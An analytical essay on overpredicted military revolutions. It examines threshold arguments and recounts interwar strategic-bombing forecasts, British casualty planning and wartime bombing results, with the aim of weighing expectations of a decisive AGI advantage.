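# Overpredicted military revolutions: strategic bombing, Strategic Computing, network-centric warfare and the case for discounting AI thresholds

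## What is a military revolution, and when has one been overpredicted?

A military revolution is a change in technology, organisation and ways of fighting large enough to make earlier forces obsolete or sharply inferior. Defence writers usually call it a revolution in military affairs, or RMA. A standard example is the English longbow, which ended the dominance of the French mounted knight in the fourteenth century. Later examples include the aircraft carrier and the nuclear-armed intercontinental missile. *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (Hundley, 1999) traces the modern debate to 1984, when Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov and other Soviet military thinkers began to argue that advanced non-nuclear weapons were bringing about a new revolution. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment took up the idea in the early 1990s.

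In the twentieth century, well-placed people forecast that the long-range bomber, machine intelligence and the networked force would each soon transform or decide wars, and all three forecasts failed. A similar expectation now surrounds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the research organisation RAND, describe a race driven by the belief that the first state to achieve AGI will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals. How far the earlier failures count against that belief depends on what the forecasters claimed and which parts of their claims were wrong.

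### Four elements

In *Cavalry to Computer*, Andrew Krepinevich (1994) counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. He argued that a revolution requires four elements: new technology, a significant number of military systems that use it, new ways of operating with those systems, and changes in how the armed forces are organised. Because all four are necessary, a new weapon alone is not a revolution on this definition.

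Germany's defeat of France in 1940 shows all four elements. The technology was the better engines, aircraft and radios of the interwar years. The systems were the tank, the dive bomber and the two-way tactical radio. The new way of operating was to break through the enemy line with fast armoured forces and drive deep into the rear. The new organisation was the panzer division, which concentrated Germany's tanks in a few specialised formations. France and Britain also had the first two elements. Krepinevich judged their armoured forces roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality. Hundley argues that the French had more and better tanks but spread them across the whole army as moving fire support for the infantry. France fell in six weeks. The campaign is about as close to a controlled comparison as a war is likely to give, though it cannot separate the effects of the new way of operating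 and the new organisation from luck and bad generalship.

Krepinevich looks for a jump in military effectiveness, often of ten times or more. Hundley, who wrote his study at RAND for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, instead asks whether the change makes some core skill of a dominant force obsolete or creates a new one in a new dimension of warfare. Carrier aircraft pass this test because they made the accurate long-range gunfire of battleships obsolete. Hundley's test is easier to apply, since nobody can measure a tenfold gain in effectiveness before a war, and not always after one. The two men agreed on the case that mattered most to them, and neither would count the American victory in the 1991 Gulf War as a completed revolution.

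A revolution in this sense can be slow, and it need not win anybody a war. Inventors had essentially finished the main technical work on the machine gun by the 1870s, but in Hundley's account it transformed European warfare only in September 1914, when German gunners stopped the Allied advance on the river Aisne. Years of trench fighting followed, so the machine gun was revolutionary but not decisive between the great powers. "Decisive" here means enough to settle a war, or to coerce an enemy, without the usual fighting by other means.

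Rivals also catch up. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, the first all-big-gun battleship, in 1906, but German shipbuilding had partly offset its lead by 1910. Krepinevich thought such monopolies had become short-lived since Napoleon's time, though he also called them "real and often decisive in war". His example was 1940, when France was defeated because it did not have the few years that Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States took to catch up.

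An overprediction is a forecast of decisive effect that did not come true in the form or by the time predicted. A forecast that comes true thirty years late, or through a different invention, still counts, because people made plans based on the original forecast. Underprediction is also common. Many American admirals, for example, doubted the power of carrier aircraft until the Battle of Midway in June 1942.

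### Threshold arguments

The forecasts that concern us mostly take one shape. A threshold argument is the claim that a technology has modest effects below some level of capability and decisive effects above it. Write *c* for the capability of the technology and *E(c)* for its effect on the outcome of a war. The argument then has two premises:

1. There is a level *c\** such that *E(c)* is modest for every *c* below *c\** and decisive for every *c* at or above it.
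2. The technology will reach *c\** by some date.

The argument that a technology will be decisive by a given date has two independent premises, that the technology would be decisive if built and that it will be built by then. Someone can believe that a thinking machine would transform war but doubt that anyone will build one soon, or expect the machine soon but doubt that it would transform war.

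Krepinevich's comparison with freezing water illustrates the first premise. Water turns to ice only when the temperature falls to 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and in the same way, he argues, the cumulative effects of technology and innovation will at some critical point overturn the old ideas of how to fight. The comparison makes the claim clear but is misleading about how much anyone knows. Physicists know the freezing point because they have watched water freeze many times, but there are no earlier crossings from which to learn a new military technology's threshold. Krepinevich's argument also differs from a strict threshold argument, because his critical point comes when all four elements have built up together rather than depending on capability alone.

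Military strength is relative, which complicates the first premise further. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes advocates of racing to assume that, at some capability level, AI gives a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, including AI from the level just below. This is a strong claim, because very advanced AI might plausibly overwhelm an opponent who has only today's systems and still fail to overwhelm one who is a few months behind. If so, the effect depends on the gap between the two sides as well as on the leader's level, and showing that the leader has crossed a threshold does not establish much on its own.

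Suppose a technology has had small effects so far, and a sceptic offers this as evidence that it will never be decisive. Someone who believes in a threshold above the present level expects small effects today, as does someone who believes there is no threshold. Observing small effects therefore gives no reason to switch from one belief to the other. Evidence from below the threshold cannot refute a threshold argument, whether the argument is good or bad.

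The protection weakens if the believer commits to a range. Suppose the believer gives a 50 percent chance that a threshold lies somewhere on a scale of ten capability levels, with each level equally likely to hold it. If the technology passes five levels and nothing decisive happens, the chance that the threshold lies on the remaining levels should drop to one in three, because half of its possible locations have been ruled out. After nine levels it should be about one in eleven. If the believer always places the threshold just above the latest level, the chance never drops and the claim is no longer a forecast.

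Some thresholds are real, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole form of argument on these grounds. A piece of uranium below the critical mass does not explode, and tests on ever larger safe pieces would never have produced a small explosion as a warning. Physicists were still right to expect the bomb, because they understood the mechanism and could calculate the critical mass from measurements on the nucleus. A contributor to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* (2018) argues more generally that futurists often go wrong by drawing straight lines from current data, and that accurate projection requires imagining discontinuities.

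One way to test a threshold argument before the threshold is reached is to examine the mechanism, as the physicists did. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) begins to do this for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the paper, superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation in order to be decisive. Engineers and strategists can assess how hard that would be.

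The other answer is to look at earlier forecasts of the same form, which are among the few things left to examine when the mechanism is vague and present evidence does not settle the question. We know how those forecasts turned out. They do not explain how AI works, but they give some evidence of how accurate informed people have been when they predicted a decisive future from an unimpressive present. *We Can See Clearly Now* (Conetta, 2006) takes the upheaval of the Second World War as its example and concludes that forecasting such revolutions is a daunting task, perhaps an impossible one. That is a reason to doubt confident denial as well as confident prediction.

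### From capability to victory

A forecast of decisive effect needs several things to go right. We can set them out as a chain of conditions with four links.

A military revolution can't happen unless the capability exists. In the 1950s enthusiasts expected a nuclear-powered aircraft with almost unlimited range to revolutionise air warfare. Reactors existed, but the engine was far too heavy to fly.

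A military revolution requires someone to field the capability at scale, with the organisation and training to use it. Britain invented the tank and ran pioneering armoured exercises on Salisbury Plain in 1926, but army leaders rejected the new formations that advocates of armoured warfare proposed, because they would have upset too much of the existing structure.

To count as a military revolution, a new capability has to survive countermeasures. Gunpowder artillery quickly broke down medieval castle walls in the fifteenth century. Sixteenth-century engineers responded with lower, thicker walls and projecting bastions, and sieges once again took months or years.

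Finally, the effect has to decide the outcome, and a military innovation can work well without doing that. *Lawrence Freedman, The Future of War*, a Modern War Institute review of the historian's 2017 book, relates his examples of Pearl Harbor and the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. In both, the attacker's strategy relied on a blow that would end the war quickly, but the war went on.

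Hundley's own chain runs from technology to device to system to operational concept to doctrine and force structure, and he stresses that a revolution can fail at any step. His chain covers in more detail the first two links of the chain used here, whose last two links involve the enemy.

If each of the four links has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole forecast has a chance of about 41 percent. A forecaster who is fairly confident at every step should therefore be unsure of the conclusion. But a sceptic can make any forecast look improbable by cutting it into enough steps and giving each a cautious-sounding number. The links may also depend on one another. A defender of the AI threshold can reply that a sufficiently capable system would itself speed up production, find answers to countermeasures and plan the campaign, so that once the first link holds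 the other three are close to certain. The threshold argument rests on this claim that enough capability brings everything else with it. Krepinevich rejected that claim for the technologies he studied, describing technology as a "necessary, but not a sufficient" condition.

### Three ways to fail

A forecast of a military revolution can fail in three ways. First, the capability may never be reached, so the threshold argument's first premise, that the capability would be decisive, goes untested. Second, the capability can arrive more or less as promised and fail to decide wars. This is the most damaging failure, because it shows that the threshold, if there was one, was not where the forecaster put it. Third, the effect can arrive much later or through a different invention. The claim was then partly right, but anyone who prepared for the original forecast prepared badly. The three historical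 cases seem to show one failure each, although bombing is especially hard to classify.

Strategic bombing is air attack on an enemy's cities, industry and transport rather than its forces in the field. Between the world wars, air theorists forecast that it could end a war in days or weeks with a "knockout blow". It did not. The theorists seem to have been wrong about when and how bombing would revolutionize war, since Hundley holds that it became a true revolution only with nuclear weapons, intercontinental bombers and ballistic missiles, between the 1940s and the 1960s.

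From 1983 to 1993 DARPA ran Strategic Computing, a program to build machine intelligence for military use. It advanced narrower fields such as speech recognition (Salisbury 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*), but Roland and Shiman found in their history of the program, *Strategic computing*, that it never achieved machine intelligence.

Network-centric warfare, a doctrine of the late 1990s, held that linking sensors, commanders and weapons in one network multiplies a force's combat power. Much of the equipment arrived, and American forces quickly won the opening campaigns in Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. But both wars then dragged on for years, so the capability seems to have arrived without deciding them. In *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (2003), Krepinevich had already cautioned that these adversaries were unimposing and that the new American capabilities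 had not yet been tested against the very different threats then emerging.

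## What did air theorists expect bombing to do before 1939?

German airships and aeroplanes dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain during the First World War and killed 1,413 people. Armies on the Western Front often lost more men than that in a day. But the raids frightened Londoners badly, and some airmen concluded that a much heavier attack could win a war by itself. Over the next twenty years they turned the idea into military doctrine, and British officials used it to estimate casualties and the number of hospital beds and coffins they would need.

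*The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, the British official history (Webster and Frankland, 1961), describes the aim of strategic bombing as depriving the enemy state of the means or the will to continue the war. The theorists disagreed about whether to attack the means or the will, and about whether an air force had to defeat the enemy's air force first.

### Four theories

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, gave the best-known version of the theory in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He thought that trenches and machine guns had made defence on the ground so strong that armies could only wear each other down, but that aircraft could fly over the front. No defender could guard every city, because the attacker chose where and when to strike, so bombers had to be destroyed at their bases. The side that did this first would hold "command of the air" and could then drop explosives,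 incendiaries and poison gas on the enemy's cities until the inhabitants forced their government to make peace, perhaps before the armies had finished mobilising. Douhet therefore wanted the army and navy to stand on the defensive while the nation put its resources into bombers.

Hugh Trenchard, who headed the Royal Air Force (RAF) at its creation in 1918 and again through the 1920s, seems to have reached a similar view independently of Douhet. Two of his best-known subordinates, Arthur Harris and John Slessor, claimed never to have heard of Douhet before the war, according to *The Prewar Development of British and American Doctrine and Airpower*, an appendix to a history of the German air force. Trenchard at first doubted the value of bombing Germany and wanted to concentrate aircraft in support of the army in France, but he changed his mind in 1918 when he took command of the bombers. He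 planned to attack industrial towns to damage the supply of weapons and frighten the working class, which he considered the most sensitive part of the German population.

Trenchard and his colleagues called the second of these results "moral effect", meaning the effect on morale, and thought it mattered more than the damage. According to an Air Ministry paper of October 1918, morale would begin to collapse before the bombers had destroyed many factories, so production would fall before the material damage was large.

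At a staff conference in July 1923, with France as the imagined enemy, Trenchard said, "The nation that would stand being bombed longest would win in the end." He expected the French to "squeal" first, so he preferred four more squadrons of bombers to four more of fighters. One senior officer objected that a French squadron that sent out twelve aircraft and got four back would lose heart too. Trenchard agreed, added that casualties affected the French more than the British, and kept to his policy. Nobody in the exchange seems to have offered evidence about how French or British civilians behaved under bombing.

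In March 1924 the Air Staff, the RAF's headquarters planners, compared two ways to open a war. Bombers could attack enemy airfields first and cities later, or attack military targets in populated areas from the first day. The planners chose the second option, though they admitted that military history seemed to favour starting with the airfields. Douhet, by contrast, wanted command of the air first. Trenchard also drew a moral line that Douhet did not. In 1928 he told his fellow chiefs of staff that it would be wrong to bomb a city only to terrorise its people, but legitimate to frighten munitions workers away from their factories and dockers away from the ships.

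Billy Mitchell, an American army airman who had met Trenchard in France, campaigned for an air force independent of the army and navy. He argued partly that bombers could defend the American coast more cheaply than battleships. His ideas about how to fight were more conventional. In his first book, he proposed an air corps of 60 percent fighters, 20 percent bombers and 20 percent observation aircraft. The corps would first find and defeat the enemy's fighters, because he thought bombing could not succeed until then. His later publicity put more weight on attacking industrial centres and contributed to his court-martial.

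The Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army taught its air officers, followed Mitchell closely in the early 1920s and then moved away from him. From about 1926 its instructors taught that an enemy's economy had "vital parts", and that destroying one of them would halt a whole section of economic life. The 1932-33 manual suggested the fuel industry as one such part. By the late 1930s the instructors saw the whole economy as a web of interdependent industries. Harold George, one of the instructors, argued that breaking this web could defeat a nation. He held that the resulting collapse of morale might be enough, and that if it was not, the enemy would still have lost the industry that a modern war requires.

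Using their own country as an example, the school's theorists estimated that destroying 49 selected electric plants in the north-eastern United States would strain the nation's economy to breaking point. Such attacks required few bombers, which suited an air corps that could not expect a large fleet. They also required great accuracy, so the bombers would have to fly by day, and planners would have to know which plants mattered. In the mid-1930s the B-17 bomber and the Norden bombsight seemed to make such accuracy possible.

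These expectations went far beyond experience. Nobody had bombed heavily enough in the First World War to affect its outcome, so the American instructors thought in terms of future aircraft, some not yet being designed. This is a threshold argument of the kind set out earlier, and the raids of 1918 were too small to be evidence for or against it.

In *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare*, Biddle (2002) finds that British and American theories of bombing both assumed that modern urban societies were fragile and interdependent, and therefore easy to disrupt from the air. She traces this assumption to politicians' and soldiers' anxieties before 1914 about how industry and city life were changing their countries. If she is right, the agreement between British and American airmen is weak support for their theory, because both groups started with the same worry.

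### "The bomber will always get through"

The theories also depended on bombers reaching their targets. In 1924 Trenchard's staff thought so little of defence that they wanted only as many fighters as public opinion and the protection of vital targets required. A 1930 Tactical School text conceded that fighters might sometimes defeat a bomber formation, but said this would be the exception if the formation was a proper one. By 1935 the school's bombing advocates said they would not ask for escort fighters unless experience proved that bombers could not get through alone, and in practice that experience would have to come from losing bomber crews. Mitchell only partly accepted that bombers would get through. He rated their ability to defend themselves quite highly, but considered enemy fighters the most serious threat to them.

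Stanley Baldwin gave the premise its famous wording on 10 November 1932, when he told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing and that "the bomber will always get through". He was then leader of the Conservative Party and a senior member of Britain's coalition government, though not prime minister. Airminded (2007), a weblog on the history of air power, transcribes the whole speech from *The Times*.

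He argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, and that an air force defending one town would have to divide the surrounding sky into sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles each, any of which might be filled with cloud or fog. It would need more fighters than it could field to have much chance of catching a stray bomber in that space. "The only defence is in offence," he said, and he explained that this meant killing women and children faster than the enemy did.

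Baldwin was speaking in a debate on disarmament. He expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and he wanted air forces abolished and civil aviation controlled so that airliners could not be turned into bombers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Threat* notes that airpower theorists often borrowed his words to promote the bomber as a war-winning weapon. He had not promised victory, and his words do not imply it, because if both sides' bombers always get through, both sides suffer, and that does not show which side will give in.

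The premise was a reasonable description of 1932. New bombers were about as fast as the fighters meant to catch them, and without radar the defenders had little idea where to look. In a Commons debate in Hansard (1933), the official record of Parliament, a speaker recalled that only 13 of the 33 aircraft in the last German raid on London in 1918 had got through. But by the end of the war the defences had brought down only about one in twenty of the hostile aircraft that came within their reach, according to *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's home defence. Both figures can be true, since bombers also turned back and broke down.

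Baldwin soon softened his claim. Airminded's *It’s that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which he repeated that some bombers would always get through but added that a strong air force could make an attacker wonder whether the raid was worth it. Clement Attlee, Labour's deputy leader, replied that the Opposition would go on quoting the 1932 version. In 1936, when Baldwin was prime minister, an MP asked him whether improved defences had disproved that version. Hansard's *Air Defence* records his reply that there had been "valuable progress" and that he could not disclose the details.

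### Fifty casualties per ton

British planners estimated how many people bombing would kill and injure by multiplying the expected weight of bombs by a fixed number of casualties per ton. Richard Titmuss's *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), the official history of Britain's wartime social services, traces that number to its source.

The Air Staff worked it out in 1924 from the raids of the First World War. Across the whole country the Germans had caused 4,820 casualties, killed and injured together, with about 300 tons of bombs, or 16 per ton. In crowded London the rate was higher. Sixteen night raids by aeroplanes in 1917-18 had killed 270 people there and injured 818, and the Air Staff estimated that the raiders had dropped 21 tons:

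(270 + 818) ÷ 21 ≈ 52 casualties per ton

Two daylight raids on London caused 121 casualties per ton of bombs. The Air Staff decided that 50 per ton was a fair assumption for densely populated areas, with a third of the casualties killed and the rest wounded.

Titmuss challenged this figure in a footnote to his next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. A later official history put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons, which lowers the rate to about 45 casualties per ton. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush for an air raid shelter in the East End had caused another 28. Excluding these lowers the rate further, to about 38. Two raids by seventeen aeroplanes caused more than 40 percent of the casualties, and a single disaster at a printing works caused 123, so the Air Staff had in effect based a national planning figure on a few bad raids.

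A constant casualty rate per ton was also wrong in principle, because people leave a city under heavy bombing and each further ton falls on fewer of them. Titmuss found that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the rate had come from, though they went on using it.

The higher figure of 72 casualties per ton came from the Spanish Civil War. In March 1938, raids that dropped 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, including 1,000 deaths. The Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department arbitrarily split the survivors equally between badly and slightly injured, which gave 24 dead, 24 seriously injured and 24 slightly injured per ton. About six months after first using the figure, the Home Office received totals for almost the whole war in Barcelona. They came to 17 casualties per ton, close to the 15 to 20 that London and other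 large British cities suffered in 1940-41. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the officials who needed the new figure ever saw it.

The expected weight of bombs grew much faster than the multiplier, which stayed at 50 or rose. The last column of this table shows each estimate multiplied by 50.

| Year | Who made the estimate | Tons of bombs a day | Casualties a day at 50 per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
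| 1924 | Air Staff, for London | 100 on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 | 5,000, then 3,750, then 2,500 |
| 1934 | Chief of the Air Staff | up to 150 | 7,500 |
| 1937 | Air Staff | 644 | 32,200 |
| 1939 | Air Ministry | 700 for the first fortnight | 35,000 |

Even the modest estimate of 1924 implied more casualties in one day than German bombing had caused in the whole of the First World War. For the 1937 estimate, planners assumed that by April 1939 Germany would have 1,710 bombers able to drop 2,250 tons a day. They subtracted a third for attacks on France and more for weather, British defences and forced landings, which left 644 tons. They then allowed for what they took to be the German love of the colossal, and warned that the Luftwaffe might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first twenty-four hours. This was about one and a half times what they thought the entire German bomber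 force could carry in a day.

If we take 700 tons a day, keep it up for sixty days and apply the multiplier, the sum is:

700 × 60 × 50 = 2,100,000 casualties

The sixty days come from the Committee of Imperial Defence, the body of ministers and service chiefs that oversaw defence planning. In 1937, when it was considering compensation for civilians, it estimated that an attack of that length would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. That total of 1.8 million corresponds to 600 tons of bombs a day, near the Air Staff's estimate for the same year. The sum above is larger because it applies the 1939 tonnage to two months, though the Air Ministry had estimated that tonnage only for the first fortnight. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* does a similar calculation, with 3,500 tons on the first day and 48 people killed or seriously wounded per ton, and also gets a little over two million.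 It warns that sixty days at that rate may well be too high.

London had about nine million inhabitants. If most of these bombs had fallen there, nearly a quarter of its people would have been killed or injured within two months, and the rest would have left long before then.

### Panic

The planners also expected panic, on even less evidence than they had for their casualty forecasts. In the winter of 1917-18, more than 100,000 Londoners sheltered in the underground railway night after night, and as many as 300,000 did so on one occasion. Perhaps half a dozen slow aircraft were enough to send them there. In 1924 the government's first committee on air raid precautions concluded from this, and from some evidence from railways and factories, that the moral effect of bombing would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect. Titmuss suggests that going underground could just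 as well be called good sense, since there were hardly any other shelters. After reading thousands of government papers from the 1920s and 1930s, he doubted that the fear of a collapse in morale rested on much more than instinct.

Politicians and doctors shared the fear. In November 1934 Winston Churchill told the Commons that continuous air attack would drive at least three or four million people out of London into the open country. In 1938 a committee of eminent psychiatrists from London hospitals suggested to the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, this would have meant three to four million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months.

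### What the forecast changed

British ministries acted on these numbers. The Ministry of Health calculated in 1938-39 that it would need 1 million to 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office estimated that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and planned for mass burials and for burning bodies in lime. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

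Officials planned evacuation partly as crowd control. In 1931 the first committee on the subject saw its task as preventing "a disorderly general flight" from London, and suggested a police cordon around the city. Between late 1937 and the autumn of 1938 London's police commissioner asked for about 17,000 regular troops, on top of 20,000 reserve constables, to control the exodus and prevent panic at the stations. The health departments later divided the country into evacuation, reception and neutral areas. When the evacuation came, officials had to coax people to leave. Only 45 percent of the expected numbers left under the official scheme, according to a review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator (1950).

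Lloyd's and the insurance companies decided in 1936 to refuse war risks, including bomb damage, and in April 1937 the Cabinet concluded that the state could not insure against them either. A committee then estimated that bombing would cause £550 million of damage in the first three weeks of a war, about 5 percent of the value of all buildings and their contents in the country. It assumed £35,000 of damage per ton of bombs, which was the rate for the worst twelve months of the previous war. The rate for that whole war was £14,250.

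Churchill, by then prime minister, complained about these forecasts in the autumn of 1941, when Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, wanted 4,000 heavy bombers to break German morale. Biddle opens her book with their quarrel. Churchill wrote that the Air Staff had greatly misled the country before the war, since the government had provided 750,000 beds for air raid casualties and had never needed more than 6,000. The unused beds alone do not show bad planning, because officials had a duty to prepare for the worst. His better objection was to the forecast itself, which Portal was now asking him to believe again with Germany as the target.

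Churchill also said that the exaggerated picture had depressed the statesmen of the time and "played a definite part" in the desertion of Czechoslovakia in September 1938, when Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany take the country's border regions. *The Prewar Development of British and American Doctrine and Airpower* supports this, saying that Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, used the RAF's gloomy estimates to great effect in winning over his Cabinet. Sir Samuel Hoare, one of his ministers, argued that the problem in a war with Germany would be "to win the war over London", and wanted all available troops kept at home in the first stages.

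The forecast very probably made it easier to give way at Munich, but the evidence does not settle whether Britain would have stood firm without it. Chamberlain had longed for peace on other grounds, and he may already have made up his mind when he used the estimate to persuade his colleagues. The Air Ministry itself concluded in September 1938 that the fear of a sudden German knockout blow was unwarranted, but years of its own warnings had already spread that fear. Churchill was not a neutral witness either. He had opposed the settlement, he was writing to win an argument with Portal, and his own speech about millions of refugees in the fields had helped to create the fear he now blamed on the Air Staff.

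### The doubters

Some in the British military doubted the forecast, or at least saw how little evidence supported it. In 1937 Lord Chatfield, the head of the navy, was the only chief of staff to question the Air Staff's estimates. He thought it illogical to rate German striking power so high when the government was also spending money on defences. In 1938 the Joint Planning Committee admitted that it lacked past experience of almost every factor in air attack, that the effects were "almost a matter for conjecture", and that it did not know how civilians would stand up to continued heavy losses.

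Others argued for air defence. Sir Warren Fisher of the Treasury, who pressed for stronger air defences, recalled that the Air Staff's representative had agreed to his wording "with a shrug of his shoulders". Hugh Dowding did the most for air defence. As the RAF officer in charge of research in the early 1930s, he backed radar and the single-seat fighter. Later, as head of Fighter Command, he fought the Air Staff to build a defence system around them. Chamberlain's government helped him, mainly because fighters cost less than bombers.

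The Spanish civil war also gave grounds for doubt. In May 1939 Emilio Mira, a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona, told the Ministry of Health that the war had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness and that hysteria was very rare. Poison gas frightened the public most, and the biologist J.B.S. Haldane tried to answer that fear with figures. In *ARP*, Haldane (1938) conceded that no mask would save someone in a room full of pure phosgene, but wrote that a mask would keep its wearer safe at one part per thousand, a concentration at which a single breath would probably kill an unprotected man.

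Germany's military advisers had drawn their own lesson from the Spanish Civil War. Strategic bombing had attracted them, but by 1939 they mostly saw the air force's job as clearing the way for the army, according to *Retrenchment and Air Defence*. On 3 September, minutes after Chamberlain announced on the radio that Britain was at war, the sirens sounded in London, and many people picked up their gas masks and prepared to see the city destroyed. The German government had no plan for an immediate attack on London. The alarm had been set off by a passenger aircraft that nobody had told the air defences about.

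## What did strategic bombing achieve in the Second World War?

Heavy raids on London began in September 1940, a year after the false alarm, and lasted through the winter. Flying bombs and rockets followed in 1944. Officials could then compare the pre-war casualty forecasts with the results of years of bombing, and Allied investigators did the same for the far heavier attack on Germany.

### Fewer dead, more homeless

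Air attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain over the whole war, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured 149,000, according to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a chapter of Titmuss's history. The Committee of Imperial Defence had expected 600,000 deaths in the first sixty days. Even the worst twenty-four hours of the war brought fewer casualties than the Air Staff's modest 1924 estimate for a day's bombing.

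The error was mostly in the casualty rate. In the night raids on London and other large cities in 1940-41, a ton of high explosive killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, most of them slightly. The ministries had planned for 50 to 72 casualties per ton, but the actual rate was 15 to 20. They had also expected a third of the casualties to die, but only about a fifth did.

Germany eventually dropped the expected weight of bombs on Britain, but slowly and over a wide area. A sixty-day attack on the Committee's scale would have delivered about 36,000 tons. By December 1941 the German air force had dropped about 57,000 tons on the United Kingdom. At 50 casualties per ton, that would have caused nearly three million casualties, about ten times the actual total for the entire war. Only about 8,200 of those tons fell in the London region, where planners had feared close to 10,000 in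 the first fortnight.

Titmuss looked for technical explanations for the gap between predicted and actual casualties. The casualty rate dropped steeply even a few miles from the centre of London, so evacuation over short distances saved many lives. Day raids also caused about 50% more casualties per ton than night raids, and the Germans bombed mostly at night. But the planners had based their predicted rate on night raids, and Titmuss thought the gap was far too wide for technical causes alone. He attributed much of it to uncritical use of the figures from 1917-18, a lack of research into the effects of bombs, and an overestimate of German strength. The three or four million cases of panic and hysteria that psychiatrists had feared also never appeared.

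However, Titmuss concluded that each ton of bombs did more damage to houses than anyone had expected. On average, one ton of high explosive on a built-up area destroyed ten houses, made another twenty-five uninhabitable for a time and slightly damaged eighty more. Bombing drove thirty-five civilians from their homes for every one it killed. Before the war the government had expected that a year of bombing might destroy 500,000 houses and substantially damage one or two million. The real attack was much lighter than the government had imagined, but by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, for a time or for good. Ministries had printed a million burial forms but were unprepared to house the survivors.

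### Radar and the move to night

By day, radar largely solved the problem Baldwin had described, of finding bombers in a cloudy sky. Coastal stations detected raiders over the sea and ground controllers sent fighters to meet them, so the defenders no longer had to patrol the whole sky. There were some 80 of these stations, according to an RAF commander's despatch in The Gazette, the British government's official journal. The Luftwaffe lost the daylight Battle of Britain against this system in the summer of 1940, and from September it turned to night raids.

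Bombers regained much of their advantage at night. According to the same despatch, a night fighter's radar had a range no greater than the fighter's height, and never much more than three miles. A ground controller therefore had to guide the pilot to within three miles of the bomber, at roughly the same height, before the radar was useful.

The RAF had already made the same move. Its daylight bombers relied on their own guns and tight formations, and they suffered such heavy losses over the North Sea in 1939 and France in 1940 that Bomber Command, the RAF's bombing force, switched mainly to night bombing. In June 1941 Churchill told Portal that British fighters needed a longer range to escort the bombers. Portal replied that a long-range fighter could never hold its own against a short-range one. Webster and Frankland record Churchill's comment that this closed "many doors".

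### The Butt Report

Night bomber crews could reach Germany safely and still not know where they were. In July 1941 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to attack nine railway targets in and around the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, on moonlit nights. The plan assumed that crews would miss by an average of 600 yards. That summer Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had a member of the War Cabinet secretariat named Butt check how close the crews were getting to their targets.

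Butt examined more than 600 photographs that night bombers had taken on over 500 sorties in June and July, and compared them with the crews' reports. Of the aircraft whose crews said they had attacked their target, one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports and one in ten over the Ruhr. It was two in five with a full moon and one in fifteen with no moon. These figures excluded aircraft whose crews had not claimed an attack. Of all the bombers sent out, about two in nine came within five miles of their target. Five miles was also a loose standard, since a circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles, much of it open country.

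Butt listed several weaknesses in the evidence. A photograph could mislead if the aircraft was banking or the flare went off late, and nearly half of the photographs did not show the moment of bombing. Officers at Bomber Command added that the weather had been bad, that the sample covered only a tenth of the sorties, and that squadron commanders tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who took over the command in 1942, later said that the best crews got the cameras, in which case the true figures were worse than Butt's. Either way, these objections were far too small to explain the gap between 600 yards and five miles. Cherwell told Churchill so, and Portal agreed that the problem was perhaps the greatest his force faced.

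Crews who could not find a railway yard might still find a city. The Air Staff had thought of area bombing, meaning attacks on whole towns, as a task for a much larger future force, but after the Butt Report it was the only thing the existing force could do. Trenchard's successors returned to his idea of attacking morale largely because their crews could hit nothing smaller than a city. Portal asked for 4,000 heavy bombers because such imprecise bombing required so many bombs.

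Radio navigation aids and a Pathfinder force, which marked targets for the crews behind it, later made bombing more accurate, though unevenly. On one raid, more than three-quarters of the photographs showed ground within three miles of the aiming point, according to the Canadian official history on the Government of Canada's website. On a raid against Berlin, only five of 468 photographs did.

### Schweinfurt

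The American air force still believed that well-armed bombers in formation could fight their way to a precise target by day. Its officers chose to attack ball bearing production because of the theory of the vital part, which they had learned at the Air Corps Tactical School. Almost every military machine needs ball bearings, and about half of Germany's supply came from plants around Schweinfurt. In the first attack, in August 1943, the Americans lost 36 of the 200 bombers.

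On 14 October the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, sent 291 B-17s to Schweinfurt. *Pointblank*, a chapter of the American official history, describes the raid. P-47 fighters escorted the bombers as far as Aachen, on the German border, where they had to turn back. German fighters attacked from there to the target and back to the Channel. Single-engined fighters came in from the front firing cannon, followed by twin-engined aircraft that fired rockets from about 1,000 yards to break up the formations. The fighters could then shoot down damaged bombers one at a time.

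Of the 291 bombers, 228 bombed the target and 60 were lost. Another 138 came home damaged. The Eighth had now lost 148 bombers in four raids within six days. A force that loses one in five bombers per raid halves in three raids unless its crews and aircraft are replaced. American gunners claimed to have shot down 186 German fighters, but German records show 38 destroyed in combat that day.

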